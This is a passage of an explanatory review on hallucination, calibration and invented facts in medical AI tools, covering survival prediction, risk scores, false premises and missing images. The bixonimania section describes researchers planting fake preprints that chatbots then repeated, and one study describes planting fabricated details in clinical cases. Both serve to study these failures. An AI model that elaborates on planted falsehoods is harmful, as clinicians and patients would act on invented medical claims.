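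Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group patients by estimated risk, find the gap between the average estimate and the actual death rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a tool estimates a 10% risk of death for 500 patients, of whom 30 die (6%), and a 40% risk for another 500, of whom 300 die (60%). The gaps are 4 and 20 percentage points, which average 12 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.12.

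A well-calibrated tool isn't necessarily useful. A tool that gave every patient the hospital's average death rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't tell a doctor which patients were at higher risk. Discrimination is the ability to rank high-risk patients above low-risk ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a patient who died had a higher estimate than one who survived. Halving all of a tool's estimates would not change its AUROC, even though a patient with a 40% risk would then get an estimate of 20%.

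According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies of clinical language models focus on discrimination and give little attention to calibration. *TRIAGE* (2026), which describes an LLM system for predicting risk from hospital measurements, reports both. The average calibration error was 0.239 for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model used without further training, so its estimates were off by about 24 percentage points on average. The researchers' own system had an error of 0.180 after training on examples and 0.038 after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. That last stage improved the main discrimination score by only 3.9%, so a study that reported discrimination alone would have missed most of the benefit. Training can evidently fix much of the problem, but a doctor who types a case into a general chatbot is using a model without that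 training.

### How long GPT-5.6-Sol expects patients to live

Patients with cancer may well ask a chatbot how long they have left. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, could predict survival from short descriptions of patients with one of five types of cancer. The patients came from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and from the Providence health network in the US. The researchers compared the model's predictions with those of random survival forests, which combine many decision trees and were trained on other patients from the same dataset.

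The LLM's average error was often close to the forest's. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, the average error was 2.35 years for the LLM and 2.16 for the forest. For prostate cancer in the same dataset, the LLM did slightly better, at 5.52 years against 6.58. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues call this accuracy surprisingly competitive. That is fair as a comparison with the forest, but predictions that are off by an average of five and a half years would not help many patients plan.

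The LLM was worse at ranking patients for every cancer in both datasets. The researchers measured this with the concordance index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, the LLM scored 0.75 and the forest 0.82, even though the LLM had the smaller average error.

An LLM that knows the typical survival for a cancer can get a decent average error without knowing much about who will do better or worse than usual. For example, suppose three patients live for 2, 4 and 6 years. Predictions of 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 years have an average error of only 1.4 years, but they rank the patients in reverse order. Predictions of 5, 7 and 9 years are each off by 3 years, but they rank the patients correctly.

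The researchers also tested calibration. If the predicted survival curves are right, about a tenth of patients should die while their own curve falls from 100% to 90%, another tenth while it falls from 90% to 80%, and so on. According to the paper's results section, GPT-5.6-Sol failed this test for every cancer in both datasets, but the discussion section lists colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence as passes, so it failed in at least eight of the ten cancer-dataset combinations. It underestimated survival more at longer horizons, so patients who ask about their long-term survival will tend to get overly pessimistic answers.

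Most of these errors are not confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' narrow sense. When the researchers ran the same MSK-CHORD prompts three times, the predictions for each patient typically varied by only about three months. Semantic entropy would probably score such answers as consistent.

Changing the prompt may affect an LLM's answer more than repeating the same prompt. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compares ways of prompting LLMs to predict which intensive care patients will die after a brain bleed. The models' classifications and the patient details they emphasized both varied substantially with the prompting strategy. The researchers advise caution about treating an LLM's number as a direct estimate of risk unless the model has been calibrated for the task.

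### Predicting deaths and readmissions

LLMs can rank patients by risk well when they have doctors' notes to read. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 LLMs with older methods, mostly on public collections of US hospital records. DeepSeek-R1, without training for the task, predicted deaths in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours of a stay with an AUROC of 0.908. GatorTron, a smaller clinical model that the researchers had trained for the task, scored 0.880.

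The LLMs did worse with tables of measurements. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.813 in predicting deaths, while AdaCare, a specialized model trained on the full dataset, reached 0.943.

The most impressive figure, an AUROC of 0.979 for DeepSeek-V3.1, comes from discharge summaries. The doctor who writes a discharge summary knows whether the patient died, so the text partly reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Zhu and colleagues therefore call this task document classification and use the admission notes to test prediction.

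The *ClinicRealm* results for 30-day readmission also need careful interpretation. The best LLM, o3-mini-high, had an AUROC of 0.876. According to *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, reviews have consistently found values of 0.60 to 0.70 for readmission models, regardless of method. A conventional neural network also reached 0.825 in the same tests, so the dataset or the definition of readmission probably explains much of the high score.

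Readmission is hard to predict because it depends on many things that hospitals don't record. A patient may come back because nobody at home could help with her tablets. If this isn't in her record, a tool that wrongly predicts she will stay well has not hallucinated.

### Reasons that are not in the record

Some faults are visible in a single output, before the patient's outcome is known. The easiest to establish is a stated reason that the patient's record does not support. If a tool estimates a 35% risk of death "because of kidney failure" and the patient's kidney tests are normal, the reason is a hallucination, whether or not the patient dies and even if 35% was a good estimate.

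Zhu and colleagues had five clinicians rate the written reasoning of the best LLM for each task on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings, with Fleiss' kappa in brackets. Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Prediction and input | Clinical accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from measurements | 3.41 (0.79) | 4.14 (0.26) |
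| Readmission, from measurements | 3.60 (0.41) | 4.30 (0.67) |
| Death in hospital, from discharge summary | 4.30 (0.59) | 4.60 (0.37) |
| Readmission, from discharge summary | 2.80 (0.72) | 3.93 (0.55) |

In all four tasks, the clinicians rated the reasoning higher for completeness than for accuracy. The gap was largest for predicting readmission from discharge summaries, where the explanations were fairly complete but often wrong. A busy doctor who judges an explanation by how thorough it looks would trust these too much. When working from the tables of measurements, the models sometimes misread or invented minor details.

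The researchers also examined the reasoning behind wrong predictions. When a model predicted a bad outcome that did not happen, the most frequent fault was a factual inconsistency or hallucination, and the model often cited incorrect data to justify the high risk. A false alarm alone does not show a fault, because correct risk estimates also produce false alarms. If a tool correctly gives 100 patients a 70% risk of death, about 30 of them will survive, and an evaluation that treats any risk over 50% as a prediction of death will record about 30 false alarms. Citing incorrect data is a fault whether or not the data caused the high estimate (a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones).

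### Steps that do not support the conclusion

An explanation can be wrong even when every fact it cites is true. Suppose the record shows that a rash appeared on Monday and the patient started amoxicillin on Wednesday, and the tool concludes that amoxicillin caused the rash. A check that compares each fact with its source would find no errors, but the conclusion is impossible because the rash came first.

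Most weak steps are less clear-cut. "The patient has a cough and a fever, so pneumonia is likely" could be reasonable for a frail man with crackles in his lungs but careless during a flu outbreak. Reviewers need medical knowledge to judge such a step and may disagree. In three of the four *ClinicRealm* tasks, the clinicians agreed less about the reasoning than about its accuracy. A hospital that reports how often its tool reasons badly should therefore also report how much its reviewers agreed.

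### Numbers that cannot all be true

Recognizing an error takes less judgment when a tool's predictions contradict each other. Suppose a tool gives a patient a 12% risk of death within 30 days and an 8% risk of death within a year. Anyone who dies within 30 days has also died within the year, so the one-year risk cannot be lower than the 30-day risk. A reader can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong before the patient's outcome is known, but can't tell from the contradiction alone which one is wrong or whether both are.

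The two numbers contradict each other only if they cover the same patients and the same causes of death, so this should be checked before calling them an error. The 8% might be the risk of dying during the rest of the year for patients who survive the first 30 days. The overall one-year risk would then be 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.08, or about 19%, which is consistent with the 12%. Or the 12% might cover death from any cause and the 8% only death from cancer. If the tool left out such a condition, the fault is in its wording rather than its arithmetic, but a doctor who reads the 8% as the overall one-year risk will still be misled.

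The second example is CHA2DS2-VASc, a clinical score that estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. Doctors use it to help decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner. Suppose a 76-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes.

| Factor | Points available | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 | 0 |
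| Hypertension | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Previous stroke, mini-stroke or clot | 2 | 0 |
| Vascular disease | 1 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 0 |
| Female sex | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

The tool lists her age, sex, hypertension and diabetes correctly but reports a score of 4. Anyone with the scoring rules can see that these factors add up to 5, but the cause of the error is less obvious. The tool may have given her one point for age, as if she were under 75, or added incorrectly. It may also have used CHA2DS2-VA, a newer version without the point for sex that European guidelines adopted in 2024. Her score on that version is 4, so the tool would have calculated correctly but mislabeled the score.

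Doctors would normally recommend a blood thinner at either score, so this error is probably benign. It would matter more for a 75-year-old woman with no other risk factors. Her correct score is 3, but a tool that gave her only one point for age would report 2. US guidelines recommend treatment for women at 3 but are less firm about it at 2.

A correct total can also hide mistakes. Suppose the tool gives the 76-year-old one point for age instead of two and adds a point for vascular disease that she doesn't have. The total is still 5, which is correct, and the listed points add up. An evaluation that compares only final scores would pass this output, although it contains an invented disease that could end up in her record. Evaluators need to check the sum and also compare each factor with the patient's record.

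### Kim and colleagues' tests of 11 models

To find out which models make such errors least often, Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks in the latest version of their study. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models with specialized medical training.

The tasks test memory as well as reasoning. In one, the model receives a link to a paper in PubMed, a database of medical research, and has to give the title. Failing at this reveals little about how a model would reason about a patient. The study's first version also penalized every incorrect answer as a hallucination. If the researchers kept that rule, the percentages reflect wrong answers in general, not only invented facts.

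The comparison doesn't show that medical training makes a model worse. Several of the medical models in the first version were small and older, such as MedAlpaca-13B. Heydari and Alavi cite later scores of 97.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% for MedGemma, Google's open medical model, but these two differ in much more than medical training. A fair test would compare the same model before and after medical training.

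Still, newer evidence points the same way. heise online's *Medicine* reports that general LLMs beat specialized clinical tools in a 2026 study. One of those tools, UpToDate Expert AI, refused 19% of the questions in one test, while the general LLMs refused 1% to 3%. A refusal can't contain a hallucination, so the ranking depends partly on how a study scores refusals. The researchers could not be certain why the clinical tools did worse, because the companies keep their systems' designs secret.

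Kim and colleagues also found that models hallucinated less when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. In the first version of the study, newer models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved moderately but consistently. The instruction probably helps less today, since many current models write out their reasoning without being asked.

Physicians then examined the remaining hallucinations and traced 64–72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. The first version describes one such error in the case of a patient with adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer, where the model listed simultaneous events as if one followed another. The model also left out the patient's very high lactate level, a sign that the body's tissues may be short of oxygen. This omission is harder to classify because the output would look the same whether the model did not identify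 lactate as important or missed the result among the others.

The physicians in the audit also worked from a small and unusual sample of 20 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2000 and 2018. The researchers chose these cases partly because they were difficult, so they may not represent everyday care. The models could also have been trained on some of them. That would reduce errors caused by missing knowledge and make reasoning errors a larger share of the errors that remained.

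The physicians agreed only moderately on what counts as a hallucination, as Heydari and Alavi note. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both people marked by the number that either marked. If two physicians each mark ten passages and six are the same, the index is 6/14, or 0.43. Given this disagreement, the range of 64–72% probably understates the uncertainty about what causes hallucinations.

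The first version contains a contradiction of the kind described above. It gives GPT-4o's hallucination rate for diagnosis as 22.0%, describes this as marginally lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash's 2.25%, and then lists Gemini's rate as 1.0%. The researchers flagged a possible discrepancy in the data, which is a good reason to prefer the later figures.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 70 clinicians, and 91.8% of those who answered reported that they had encountered an AI hallucination. Some presumably skipped the question, because no whole number out of 70 gives 91.8%. Heydari and Alavi add that most respondents came from regions with strong AI infrastructure. The survey is decent evidence that clinicians who use these tools notice hallucinations, but the percentage doesn't measure how often, because a clinician who has seen one hallucination in a year of daily use counts the same as a clinician who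 sees one every morning.

### Invented patients in training data

Hallucinations can also affect predictions through the data used to build the model. Some researchers use generative AI to produce synthetic patient records, which imitate real ones without exposing private information, and then train prognostic models on them. In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) tested whether invented patients make the models' predictions worse.

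The researchers defined a hallucination as a synthetic record with no exact match in the real population from which the training data came. The record might be impossible, such as a woman with prostate cancer, or describe a plausible patient who does not exist. They started with 12 large health datasets, including birth registries and hospital discharges, and made 6,354 versions with different sets of variables. They trained seven kinds of generator on each version, using samples of 10,000 records.

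The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, but the definition makes a high rate almost inevitable for detailed records. Thirty yes-or-no variables allow over a billion combinations, and the largest of the 12 populations had about four million people, so most combinations don't occur in it. The rate rose as the data became more complex, as one would expect.

Pilgram and colleagues then trained two kinds of prognostic model on the synthetic records and tested them on real patients. For most generators, a higher hallucination rate had no significant effect. The largest significant effect was a 0.0002 drop in AUROC for each percentage point increase in the hallucination rate, or 0.02 if the rate went from zero to 100%. They conclude that hallucinations may be very common in synthetic data without necessarily making it less useful for prognosis.

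The conclusion is reasonable for this definition, but the researchers could estimate the effect for only about 20% of the trained generators, because the hallucination rate varied too little in the rest. Synthetic data also made some predictions worse. On California hospital discharges, one kind of prognostic model had a median AUROC of 0.810 when trained on real records and 0.666 when trained on synthetic ones. The hallucination rate explained almost none of such differences, perhaps because it counts impossible patients, such as a woman with prostate cancer, the same as plausible invented ones.

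The test also measured only how well the models ranked patients. If a generator's records contained twice as many deaths as the real ones, a model trained on them might still rank patients correctly but estimate about double the true risk for many of them.

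## Invented medical facts and acceptance of false premises

Patients can catch some errors in their own records, but few could say whether a drug, a body part or a journal article exists, so false statements about medicine in general need a different kind of check. An LLM can invent such a statement unprompted, or it can accept a false premise, which is an untrue statement from the user or a document, and build on it. Users who are careful not to give a model false premises still can't stop it from inventing facts.

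### The "basilar ganglia"

In 2024 Google presented Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, in a preprint and a blog post. Both included output that mentioned the "basilar ganglia", which do not exist. The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* describes the term as conflating two distinct structures.

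Google gave two explanations for the error. After the neurologist Bryan Moore reported it, the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without a correction notice, and employees told him it was a typo. Moore then publicly criticized the silent edit. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Google restored the original word and wrote in a caption that "basilar" was a common mis-transcription that Med-Gemini had learned from its training data and that the meaning was unchanged. Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* noted that the research paper still contained the error.

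"Typo" is a poor description, because a model wrote the word and the edit removed evidence of how that model performs. The training-data explanation is more plausible, since radiologists dictate many of their reports and transcription could easily turn "basal" into "basilar". A model trained on those reports would learn "basilar ganglia" as a likely phrase. Google could test this by counting how often the phrase occurs in the training reports. Google's claim about the meaning holds only for readers who guess that "basilar" should be "basal". A reader who thought of the basilar artery would look for damage in the brainstem.

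*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, reports that the patient-safety organization ECRI found other chatbots inventing anatomy, recommending unnecessary tests and suggesting incorrect diagnoses.

An invented body part or drug is easy to check because a textbook or drug database won't list it. A real drug with an invented use will pass that check, and it is more dangerous because a pharmacy can supply it. Writing about orthodontics in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) similarly object to hallucination rates that count a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol equally, since a clinician would act on them very differently.

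### References that exist but don't support the claim

A false reference can be a link to nothing, or a real article that does not support the statement it accompanies. Stanford researchers measured both faults in five early LLMs, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). They asked the models 1,200 medical questions, split each answer into individual statements, and had GPT-4 check every statement against that answer's sources. In a sample that doctors also reviewed, GPT-4's judgments matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

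Four of the five models often produced web addresses that did not work. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, avoided this problem, but up to 30% of its statements lacked support from its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If the unsupported statements had been scattered at random, an answer with five statements would have been fully supported only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). About half of the answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in particular answers. Questions from a Reddit forum for the public were the hardest, with only 30% of answers fully supported.

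A statement may be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. In one of the Stanford examples, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and need less energy. The answer was still correct, because 360 joules was the standard adult dose for monophasic devices. Another citation would mislead anyone who trusted it without reading it. The model wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source concluded that the evidence did not support this.

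These models are long obsolete, and newer evidence suggests that clinical search tools have largely stopped inventing references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 standardized prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated. If the citations were independent, this result would put the true fabrication rate below about 0.06% with 95% confidence.

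They did not test whether the articles supported OpenEvidence's claims. In the Stanford study, web search fixed the links, but cited sources still failed to support claims. OpenEvidence gave about 33 references per answer. A doctor between appointments might open one or two, and would learn little about the rest from finding that those exist.

### One fabricated detail per case

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*, tested how LLMs respond when the user supplies a falsehood. They wrote 300 short clinical cases and planted one fabricated detail in each, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave the cases to six LLMs and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

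| Condition | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 66% | 53% |
| Prompt with a caution added | 44% | 23% |

GPT-4o performed best. The worst model, which Medical Economics (2025) identifies as a distilled version of DeepSeek, elaborated on the invented detail in more than 80% of cases. A one-line caution that the input might contain inaccuracies helped, but two-thirds of the failures remained. Omar and colleagues found no significant improvement from lowering the temperature, as one would expect if accepting the invented detail is already the model's most likely response. Shorter cases were slightly more likely to produce a hallucination.

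These rates apply only to prompts that contain a fabrication, so they are not error rates for ordinary use. Suppose one question in 1,000 named a non-existent test. A model that accepted 66% of them would make this error in fewer than one question in 1,000. False premises can also be accidental. A patient may misremember the name of a test, or speech recognition may turn a doctor's words into a term that nobody uses.

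A caution could also make a model doubt real but rare conditions. A hospital that adopts one should test it on genuine rare findings as well as invented ones, because a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would score perfectly on the invented findings but be of little use to a specialist.

Newer models do not necessarily hallucinate less. Respan, a software vendor, reports that in a 2026 follow-up GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases under the default prompt, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 is no longer current, but the result is a reason to repeat the test with each new model.

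### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how information gets into LLMs. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition with sore eyes and discolored eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 they posted two blog articles and two preprints about it.

An attentive reader would have seen that the preprints were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university does not exist. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the papers credited the Starship Enterprise for the use of its laboratory and the Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. The text also said that the entire paper was made up.

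By April 2024, chatbots were repeating the claims. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Chatbots gave some of these answers to users who named the disease and others to users who asked about discolored eyelids and blue light. The latter cases are worse because the user had supplied no false term.

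When Osmanovic Thunström described red or pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They eventually suggested bixonimania, but only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient with ordinary eye strain might never have seen that diagnosis, but a worried patient who kept rejecting the common explanations could have.

The April answers more likely came from live web searches than from training data, because the first blog article appeared only in March 2024 and developers usually need months to train and release a model. Osmanovic Thunström, however, emphasizes training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use. If the answers did come from searches, removing the pages from the search results would have helped at once, whereas a falsehood learned in training stays in the model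 until its developers correct it.

Three researchers in India then cited one of the hoax preprints in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Like the invented aspirin allergy, the disease now appeared to have independent confirmation. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made it look more real to the chatbots. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, and the preprint server has removed both preprints.

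The experiment gives no error rate because nobody measured what share of questions produced the fake disease. It shows that a handful of web pages can be enough to put a fake disease into an AI tool's answers when nothing else has been written about the topic. A hoax about aspirin would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

### Hallucination or faithful use of a bad source

If a chatbot finds a blog post about bixonimania and repeats it accurately, the answer is false but faithful to its source, so it is not a hallucination under the definition that Maynez and colleagues use for summaries. The preprints, however, stated that they were made up. A chatbot that read one and described bixonimania as a real disease misrepresented the preprint.

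The planted details in the clinical cases need a similar distinction between repeating a false detail and elaborating on it. Suppose a case mentions a high level of "velorin", a blood protein invented for this example. A model that writes "velorin was high" in its summary has repeated its source. If it adds that high velorin suggests early kidney damage, it has invented a medical claim that appears neither in the case nor anywhere else. Omar and colleagues counted elaboration, so most of what they measured should qualify as hallucination even under a source-based definition.

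Whether repetition alone is acceptable depends on the tool. An AI scribe that writes "patient reports a positive velorin test" may be working correctly, since the clinician needs to know what the patient said. A decision-support tool that recommends treatment on that basis is failing, because the clinician relies on it for medical knowledge. It would be reasonable to call the recommendation a hallucination and the scribe's note a faithful record of an error.

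### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A question about an image contains a false premise if the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to describe images the models had never received. They define a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent image without expressing uncertainty or saying that the image is missing.

The Stanford team built a test called Phantom-0 by taking questions about images in 20 categories, including several in medicine, and removing the images. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these models. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

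Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which they describe as invented details within a valid task. In a mirage, the task itself is invalid because there is no image to interpret. The distinction helps locate the fault, but a mirage is also an extrinsic hallucination in the sense used for summaries, because nothing in the model's input supports the description.

The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, including chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and photographs of skin, and repeated each question 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" was among the most common answers, and in some runs the output flagged the missing image or contained no diagnosis. But diseases, taken together, were much more common, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph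 of a mole failed to upload could therefore get a diagnosis of melanoma and have no way of knowing that the model had received no image.

A model can also ignore an image that it did receive. To estimate how much test scores depend on the images, Asadi and colleagues calculated a "mirage score" by dividing each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly with images and 45% without them has a mirage score of 75%. The average scores of four models across six sets of questions were 70–80%, and medical questions tended to have the highest scores.

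This ratio overstates how much the models infer from the text because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that learned nothing from the text would still be right 25% of the time by guessing. If it reached 50% with the images, its mirage score would be 0.5. The team also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test. On questions it had not seen, it beat both the leading image models and the average radiologist, which chance is unlikely to explain. Unlike the model, the radiologists had not practiced on thousands of similar questions, so the result is evidence of clues in the test's wording and only weak evidence about anyone's ability to read an X-ray.

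GPT-5.1 also did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model answers more cautiously when told to guess. Whatever the reason, a test that asks models to guess will underestimate how well they can answer without the image.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) proposes a way to look for mirages when an image is present. The researchers compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, then test whether the model's internal activity reveals which answers are mirage-like. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is only a proxy. A model might say "no fracture" both times because it examined a normal X-ray the first time and guessed the second.

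### Whether tools sold to clinicians do better

Chatbots labelled as medical can still be inaccurate. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) tested 1,500 medical chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT and published in OpenAI's store. They classified 25–30% as having low factual accuracy. Among the 1,000 most popular, accuracy barely correlated with the number of conversations or with reviews. Each chatbot answered an exam-style clinical scenario five times, so the results are more useful for comparing chatbots on a common task than for estimating how often they mislead real users.

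Companies that sell tools to clinicians have more to lose from false answers. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison, led by researchers at NYU Langone Health, of two such tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose LLMs. Wolters Kluwer built the latter tool around its long-established medical reference. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and heise online give the scores.

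| System | MedQA exam questions (correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' ratings on real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

None of these scores measures how often a model hallucinates. MedQA measures only accuracy on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and choosing a wrong answer is not the same as inventing a fact. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA is three questions, which could easily be chance. HealthBench grades written answers against criteria set by doctors, so an answer can lose points for omissions as well as errors.

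The ratings come closest to measuring false statements. The researchers took 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked a GPT model at work. Three of 12 doctors rated each answer for clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system wrote it. Correctness and safety bear on false statements, but an average of all four ratings doesn't show whether an answer scored low for a wrong dose or a confusing paragraph. Safety ratings showed no statistically significant difference. According to heise online, the raters' comments about OpenEvidence more often concerned incomplete content and safety-relevant omissions, so its lower score is not good evidence that it invented more.

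Both companies objected. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the study appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, replied that his team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and his institution required.

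OpenEvidence also argued that the general models had probably seen the public test questions in training. In a press article carried by the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, said that LLMs grade the answers in HealthBench and "tend to reward family resemblance". OpenAI created HealthBench, and its own model came first. These are good reasons to discount the first two columns.

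They don't apply to the doctors' ratings, because the 100 questions were never public. UpToDate objected that this also prevents anyone else from reproducing the result, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The sample may also favor general models, because it consists of questions that doctors had already chosen to ask one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that fluent, conversational answers would have an advantage too.

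A preprint from the same month reached the opposite result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compares OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 and, unlike the NYU study, includes ratings of source quality and verifiability. It appears to be the study in which Spichak says OpenEvidence performed best. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers, so its interest in the outcome was at least as strong as the one it alleged at NYU.

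*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also ranked OpenEvidence first among ten systems on 365 real-world scenarios, with a score of 0.447. On standardized scenarios it scored 0.363, and Baichuan-M4, another medical system, came first. The researchers had to use OpenEvidence through its website, under different conditions from the other models, and they warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general.

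The systems' ranking therefore depends on the questions, the raters and the qualities they rate. To find out which tools make fewer false statements, researchers could give current products the same unpublished questions, split the answers into claims as the Stanford team did in 2024, and have doctors check each claim against the evidence. They would also need to report refusal rates, such as UpToDate Expert AI's 19%, separately.

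## Why generative models produce plausible errors

Two of the commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls, though nobody had examined the patients. Clinical notes usually have an examination section, and developers train language models to continue text in the usual way. Many plausible errors seem to arise because the model fills gaps in its input with whatever was typical in its training data, which makes the result look right.

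This is hard to prove for a sentence in a note, but in medical imaging, researchers can often calculate which parts of an image the scanner's measurements determine and which the software has to supply.

### Two pixels and one measurement

Software reconstructs an image from a scanner's measurements. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner records only their sum, which for one patient is 10. Healthy tissue with values of 5 and 5 would give this reading, but a bright lesion beside dark tissue, with values of 9 and 1, would give it too. The software cannot tell from the measurement alone which image is correct.

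The null space of a scanner is the set of changes to an image that leave the measurements the same. In this two-pixel example, it contains every change that adds an amount to one pixel and subtracts the same amount from the other. The image (9, 1) is (5, 5) plus (4, −4), and (4, −4) is in the null space because its values add up to zero. The scanner measures (5, 5), but the software has to get (4, −4) from a source other than the measurements.

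Older software relies on a rule that someone wrote, such as a preference for smooth images. AI tools learn from earlier scans what to expect, and researchers call this expectation a prior. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 training patients with a sum of 10 had healthy tissue and 5 had the lesion. A tool could use this information in at least three ways.

| Method | Output | Average result in 100 similar patients |
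|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest image | Always (5, 5) | Misses all 5 lesions |
| Average the possible images | Always (5.2, 4.8) | Shows the same faint trace of a lesion in everyone |
| Draw at random according to the prior | (5, 5) 95% of the time, otherwise (9, 1) | Misses 4.75 lesions and invents 4.75 |

Every output adds up to 10, so all of them would pass a check against the measurement. The first method makes the fewest outright errors, but all of its errors are in patients with a lesion. If the training patients had come from a cancer center where 95% had the lesion, the same method would show a lesion in every healthy patient.

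Granstedt and colleagues explain that imaging always loses some information and that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail the scanner did not measure.

Real scanners have much larger null spaces. If a scanner takes a quarter as many measurements as the image has pixels, at least three quarters of the image's dimensions are in the null space. Scanners also measure some features too faintly to be useful. Suppose the two-pixel scanner also recorded the difference between the pixels, at 1% of its strength. The lesion would give a reading of 0.08 and healthy tissue 0, so noise of 0.1 could hide the lesion or make healthy tissue look like one. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) therefore uses a generalized null space, which includes the parts of an image that software cannot recover stably. It defines separate "hallucination maps" for errors in this space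 and errors in the measured part.

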